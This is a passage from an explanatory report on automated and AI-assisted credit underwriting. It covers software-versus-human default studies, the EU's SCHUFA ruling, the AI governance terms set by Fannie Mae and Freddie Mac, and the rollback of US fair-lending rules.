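Lenders usually give software the safer applicants, so simply comparing its results with those of human underwriters would be misleading. Khoei found two lenders, the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, that were noticeably more likely to use software once a borrower's credit score passed a certain cutoff, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below these cutoffs were otherwise alike. Before the pandemic, software and people did equally well with these borrowers. Among loans made afterward, those decided by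 software were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year and 14.3 percentage points more likely within three.

Those estimates are hard to take literally, because only 2.7 percent of the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. Crossing the cutoff changed the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8 percentage points, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to the small group of loans whose underwriting changed. A modest error in measuring that difference would therefore produce a large error in the estimates.

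A second comparison gives more believable numbers. Khoei compared lenders that relied almost entirely on software, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that used both software and human judgment, such as Toyota and Ally. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate at the fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others, against an average default rate of 4.7 percent. The difference was largest among borrowers with low incomes and low scores. But the two groups of lenders served different customers, whom the pandemic may have affected differently.

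Khoei argues that people adjusted sooner than the software did. Government relief had temporarily raised many credit scores, and layoffs were concentrated in a few industries. Loans that people underwrote became smaller and had shorter terms relative to those that software approved, as would be expected if underwriters were being cautious, although nobody observed their reasoning. The gap in defaults later narrowed, perhaps because lenders had retrained their models on newer data.

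The lenders that used both software and human underwriters could shift only 2.6 percent of their loans from software to people, because they had too few underwriters and could not train new ones quickly. A lender that wants human judgment in a crisis has to keep employing underwriters in the years when their judgment adds little.

For mortgages, Gao and colleagues found no extra defaults on FHA loans that software approved in place of people, even over a period that included the pandemic. The findings are compatible because lenders made those mortgages several years earlier, and an underwriter in 2016 could not have anticipated the pandemic.

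### A European test of who decided

In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on when a credit score itself counts as a decision. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

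The court disagreed. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with limited exceptions. The court held that calculating the score is already such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bureau would deny having decided anything and the lender would be unable to explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

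This is close to a legal definition of a de facto decision, since it depends on what the lender does with the output and not on who signs. It has no force in the United States, but the American figures show how it might apply there. Lenders refused about 60 percent of the applications that a mortgage system did not accept. The German lenders refused "almost every" such application, so American lenders on average draw less strongly on a bad result. American lenders followed 93 percent of "accept" results, which is closer to the German pattern, but applicants who get their loans have little reason to challenge the decision.

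The 60 percent probably understates the software's influence on refusals, because the data leave out people who withdrew after a bad result. But a lender may refuse an applicant the software also rejected simply because she has no savings. Measuring how much the software's result influences lenders would require changing the result while keeping the application the same. Something like this happened in 2021. The Community Home Lenders Association, which represents smaller lenders, complained to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac about unannounced changes to both systems, according to The Markup. Its members had discovered the changes when previously approved applicants were suddenly denied.

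An average also hides differences between lenders. At the small institutions that refuse to underwrite by hand, the software would count as having made the decision under the European test. If another lender used the same software but approved half of the applicants the software referred for manual underwriting, the same result would count only as a recommendation.

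## Language models and AI agents in mortgage lending, 2023 to 2026

Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product Advisor assess loan applications using information that someone has to collect first. Traditionally, a person read the borrower's pay stubs, asked about any gaps in employment and typed the figures into a form. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, can now do much of this work. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a series of steps, such as noticing that a bank statement is missing, asking the borrower for it and adding it to the file.

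By 2026 lenders were using AI at many stages of a mortgage, but the two systems from 1995 still rated most borrowers.

### The jobs lenders give to AI

Much of what is published about AI in mortgage lending comes from people who sell it or advise on it. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, an alert by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha published by Best Law Firms, describes lenders using AI from the borrower's first inquiry through underwriting, pricing and quality control. The AI is often part of a vendor's product, such as a tool that processes documents or verifies income and assets. The firm sells advice on AI compliance and gives no figures for how many lenders use each kind of tool, so the alert is more useful for showing the range of uses than how common they are.

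Lenders may not know how much AI they use, as the title of Chrisman Commentary's *AI Is Already in Your Mortgage Company. Do You Know Where?* (2026) implies. Staff also use public chatbots. "Everybody's starting to consume that," Joe Sorbello of the software firm Lender Toolkit said in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*, adding that AI might learn "something wrong". Sorbello oversees an underwriting platform that his company sells, so he has a commercial reason to be wary of free tools.

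One loan buyer has expressly allowed lenders to use AI for the modest task of looking up its rules. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) changed the company's guide so that lenders could load the text into generative AI tools from December 10, 2025. An underwriter can then ask whether the nurse's overtime counts as income and get an answer drawn from the current rules. The permission shows that Freddie Mac expected lenders to work this way, but not how many do.

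Lenders also use chatbots to answer questions from people considering a loan. Several states, including California and New York, have passed or proposed laws that require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with a machine. Borrowers seem divided about letting AI make mortgage decisions. In a survey by the lender Lower, nearly half of Americans were comfortable with it (Once, 2026, *Nearly half of Americans comfortable with AI mortgage decisions*). Bob Jennings, who runs the mortgage technology company TrustEngine, argues in an interview that quoting rates is not the same as giving advice (Sexton, 2026, *AI can fly the plane, but borrowers still want a pilot*).

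ICE, a large software seller, builds AI agents into the programs that lenders use to process mortgages, but promises in *The AI native mortgage* that AI will "not be used to make final decisions on approvals, pricing, or disclosures". It also says that a person must authorize any movement of cash after the loan closes. This is a seller's description of its own product and reveals little about how lenders use it. An underwriter who accepts all of the agent's findings is only formally making the final decision.

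### Desktop Underwriter without a minimum score

A lender could ask a language model to judge the nurse's whole file but would still need an acceptable underwriting result to sell the loan. Fannie Mae's November 2026 update to its credit score rules addressed loans that go through Desktop Underwriter and loans that lenders underwrite manually. WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports that most loans go through Desktop Underwriter.

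Language models therefore affect the credit decision mainly through the information they supply. At Countrywide in 2007, the underwriting software applied its rules correctly to incomes that no one had independently checked. A language model that misreads a pay stub would cause the same problem, because Desktop Underwriter would assess the borrower using the wrong income.

Meanwhile, Fannie Mae has given Desktop Underwriter more latitude. The software used to require a credit score of at least 620, or an average of 620 when several people borrowed together. Fannie Mae's *Announcement SEL-2025-09* (2025) removed that minimum for new loan files from November 16, 2025. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year. Desktop Underwriter now relies on its own "comprehensive analysis of risk factors", according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score*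 (2025).

Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the removal of Fannie Mae's minimum credit score for Desktop Underwriter loans a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. He may be right about underwriting, because a borrower with a score of 610 must still pass the software's assessment. But anybody could read the old minimum. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* describes its replacement as a credit risk standard based on the software's own evaluations, and a lender can learn whether an applicant meets that standard only by running the application.

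A year later, Fannie Mae had not restored the minimum score for Desktop Underwriter, according to *Selling Policy Communications*, its running list of updates through November 24, 2026. Loans underwritten by people must still meet minimum scores, and revised minimums apply to loans sold on or after February 22, 2027. In 1995, Freddie Mac had told lenders to give borrowers with scores below 620 the most careful human review. By 2026, a fixed-rate loan to a borrower with a score of 610 had to go through Desktop Underwriter for Fannie Mae to buy it.

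Fannie Mae has also opened credit scoring to competition. In April 2026 it approved VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three national credit bureaus, and FICO 10T, a newer FICO score that accounts for changes in a borrower's balances over time. VantageScore began with a limited group of lenders and became available to all lenders in September. FICO 10T is to follow, and in July Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical data on it. *Fannie, Freddie release FICO 10T historical data* (Finkelstein, 2026) describes the release as another milestone toward using newer scores. A choice of scores could revive the old worry that lenders will pick whichever one gives the borrower the highest rating.

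### Who answers for an AI loan officer

The SAFE Act, the federal law on licensing loan officers, does not require a license for an AI loan officer. Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, reports that other laws and regulators still call for a person to be responsible, and advises readers not to expect a fully automated loan soon. A lender whose agent quotes a borrower the wrong terms still faces the consequences, even though the agent needed no license.

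The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, addressed this uncertainty in a paper it produced with lawyers from the firm Orrick. Orrick's *Examining AI-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law* (2026) describes the paper as a study of how existing federal laws apply to AI at each stage of a mortgage. *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the association found it unclear how lenders should comply with the SAFE Act and Regulation Z, which governs loan disclosures. The association asked for one framework based on general principles and recommended testing, documentation and "human-in-the-loop" oversight.

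"Human in the loop" could describe an underwriter who compares the AI's figures with the pay stubs, or one who clicks "confirm" forty times an hour. Lenders have an interest in such flexible wording because they would pay for the reviewer's time. MISMO (2026), the industry's standards body, tried to supply some of the detail in June by releasing a toolkit to help lenders of all sizes write AI policies and set up controls.

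### The loan buyers' terms

The more binding rules come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because a lender that breaks them may lose its ability to sell loans. In *AB 2022-02* (2022), their regulator, the FHFA, told the two companies how to manage the risks of their own AI. According to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*, this framework now extends to the lenders that sell to them. That matters particularly for nonbank lenders, which bank regulators do not examine.

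The table compares Best Law Firms' summary of Freddie Mac's terms with the April version of Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Fannie Mae updated its letter on October 21.

| | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | March 3, 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Responsibility for AI policy | Senior executives must approve it | An "owner" must review it at least once a year |
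| Audits | Regular internal and external audits against recognized standards | None specified |
| Monitoring | For declining performance, bias and security problems | Left to the lender's own risk policies |
| Losses from the lender's AI | Lender must indemnify Freddie Mac | No separate indemnity |

Fannie Mae's letter also applies to AI that a lender gets from vendors, which the lender must control at least as strictly as its own. The lender must disclose on request what types of AI it uses, how and why it uses them, and what safeguards it has in place.

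The April letter's terms are fairly general. They concern system-level review and do not require a person to examine individual loans. A lender could comply by maintaining a policy document and having a manager reread it every year, without measuring how often its AI misreads a borrower's income. Freddie Mac's audits are more demanding, but an audit can check that a lender followed its procedures without testing whether those procedures catch errors.

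The indemnity may do more to restrain lenders than any of the procedures. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* calls it the most significant clause, because the lender must cover all liabilities, losses and damages that arise from its use of AI. KPMG advises companies on such risks, so it has reason to stress them. Lenders were already liable for false income figures under their ordinary warranties, so the indemnity may add little for that kind of error. It could add a lot when the damage extends beyond a single loan, for instance if borrowers sued Freddie Mac over how a lender's AI had treated them.

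### Answers that vary between runs

A scorecard always gives the same total for the same facts, but a language model generates its answer from probabilities and, depending on its settings, may answer the same question differently the next day. Suppose the nurse's $7,500 a month includes $600 of overtime. In one run the model counts the overtime, and her debt-to-income ratio is 42 percent. In another it leaves the overtime out and counts only $6,900 of income, which raises the ratio to almost 46 percent.

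The opinion article *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model* (Chang, 2026) argues that such variation, together with layers of vendors, can leave a lender unable to reconstruct why it denied a loan or to defend itself against a repurchase claim. For example, if Fannie Mae questions the nurse's income in 2029, nobody may be able to rerun the model because the vendor replaced it in 2027.

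The problem is partly solvable because a warranty concerns whether the income was correct, not whether the same model would calculate it again. The AI vendor TRUE recommends that lenders record where each figure came from, how they independently validated it and whether anyone changed it, according to National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*. TRUE has a product to sell, but the advice is sound, since the record lets an auditor check the pay stub instead of the model. Lenders have to keep this record deliberately, because Best Law Firms warns that vendors' systems may not retain prompts, outputs and usage logs by default.

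Human underwriters' decisions vary too. In Freddie Mac's contest of the 1990s, two groups of underwriters reviewed the same thousand loans, and the second group rejected about half of the loans the first had approved. Lenders accepted this because each underwriter signed her file and could be asked about it later. A language model can also produce a fluent account of its reasoning, but that account may not describe what determined the answer.

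### Federal regulators stop looking for disparate impact

While the loan buyers were adding controls, the OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the FDIC followed in August, according to Independent Banker's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025). Examiners had been using the concept to press banks about AI. Leslie Sowers, a lawyer interviewed in Alix's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (2025), recalled examiners asking whether banks tested the outcomes of their AI underwriting models and expecting them to justify any difference between groups.

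The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule, but it remains in force. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The publication expects the losing side to appeal and the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration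 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Mortgage lenders have gained less freedom than other lenders because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest over the effects of its AI models on Black and Hispanic applicants, though the company denied the allegations. Mark Wuchte, a risk consultant at Baker Tilly, told Alix that most banks would probably keep testing. Sowers warned that banks that stopped could face liability when examiners under a later administration review these years.

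Even so, the change reduces scrutiny of software more than scrutiny of staff decisions. A disparate-impact test is a form of system-level review that examines a model's results across whole groups of applicants. Federal bank examiners at the two agencies now look only for disparate treatment, which is most likely to turn up where staff make exceptions for some applicants and not others. A lender that applies its software's answer to everyone faces little risk in such an examination. Lenders therefore have as strong an incentive as before to avoid overrides, but examiners no longer apply one of the main checks on the model.

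### The cost of reading the file

The software of the 1990s left people to gather and check documents, and language models can take over much of that work. In another opinion article, *Why Mortgage's Regulatory Floor is an AI Moat*, Shivam (2026) argues that AI can cut underwriting time and improve lenders' finances, but only if compliance and human accountability come first.

The savings are easy to exaggerate because a mistake costs much more than an hour of work. Suppose AI saves a lender $150 per loan, and the lender loses $60,000 on each loan it has to buy back. One additional repurchase in every 400 loans would cancel the saving. A lender should therefore want good evidence about errors before it stops checking the AI's work. But savings appear in the first month, while repurchase demands may take years to arrive, and in 2007 Countrywide's managers gave much more weight to the immediate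 savings.

### Compared with the systems of 1995

Freddie Mac could test its model against the outcomes of old loans, and it published results that favored the software. Newer credit scores can be tested in much the same way, which is one use for the historical data on FICO 10T. Language models that read documents are easier to test in one respect, because a lender can compare the extracted income with the pay stub the same day instead of waiting for defaults. A language model that judged credit risk would be much harder to test. Freddie Mac followed its thousand loans for years, and in that time a vendor would probably replace a language model several times. Best Law Firms adds that some machine-learning systems update continuously, so a system that passed its initial tests may later behave differently.

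Who bears the losses has changed even more. In the 1990s a lender that followed an "accept" could get relief from some of its warranties, so deferring to the software reduced its risk. A lender that relies on its own AI gets no such relief from these terms, and it takes on an indemnity if it sells to Freddie Mac, so it has a reason to keep checking the AI. But Fannie Mae widened its Day 1 Certainty relief in the same update that ended the 620 minimum, so lenders are still rewarded for trusting tools that the buyer has approved. If the buyers approve language models on the same terms, lenders will have much less reason to check them.

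Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons. Scorecards made this fairly simple, since a clerk could see where the applicant had lost points. Best Law Firms points out that modern models may combine so many variables that even their developers struggle to explain a result. As long as AI only reads the documents, a lender can trace most errors. If the lender rejects the nurse for insufficient income, somebody can check the pay stub and find the missing overtime. That would not be possible if a language model had simply rated her a poor risk.

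In the 1990s, lenders first stopped having people review the safest borrowers, those rated "accept", but kept human review for the rest. With language models, they divide the work mainly by task. According to Best Law Firms, lenders are moving toward validating and monitoring AI more strictly where it directly affects credit decisions, and controlling it more lightly elsewhere. Lighter control may be a mistake for reading documents, because the defective loans from Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane, where loan processors mainly entered and confirmed borrowers' details, suggest that this is not a low-stakes task.
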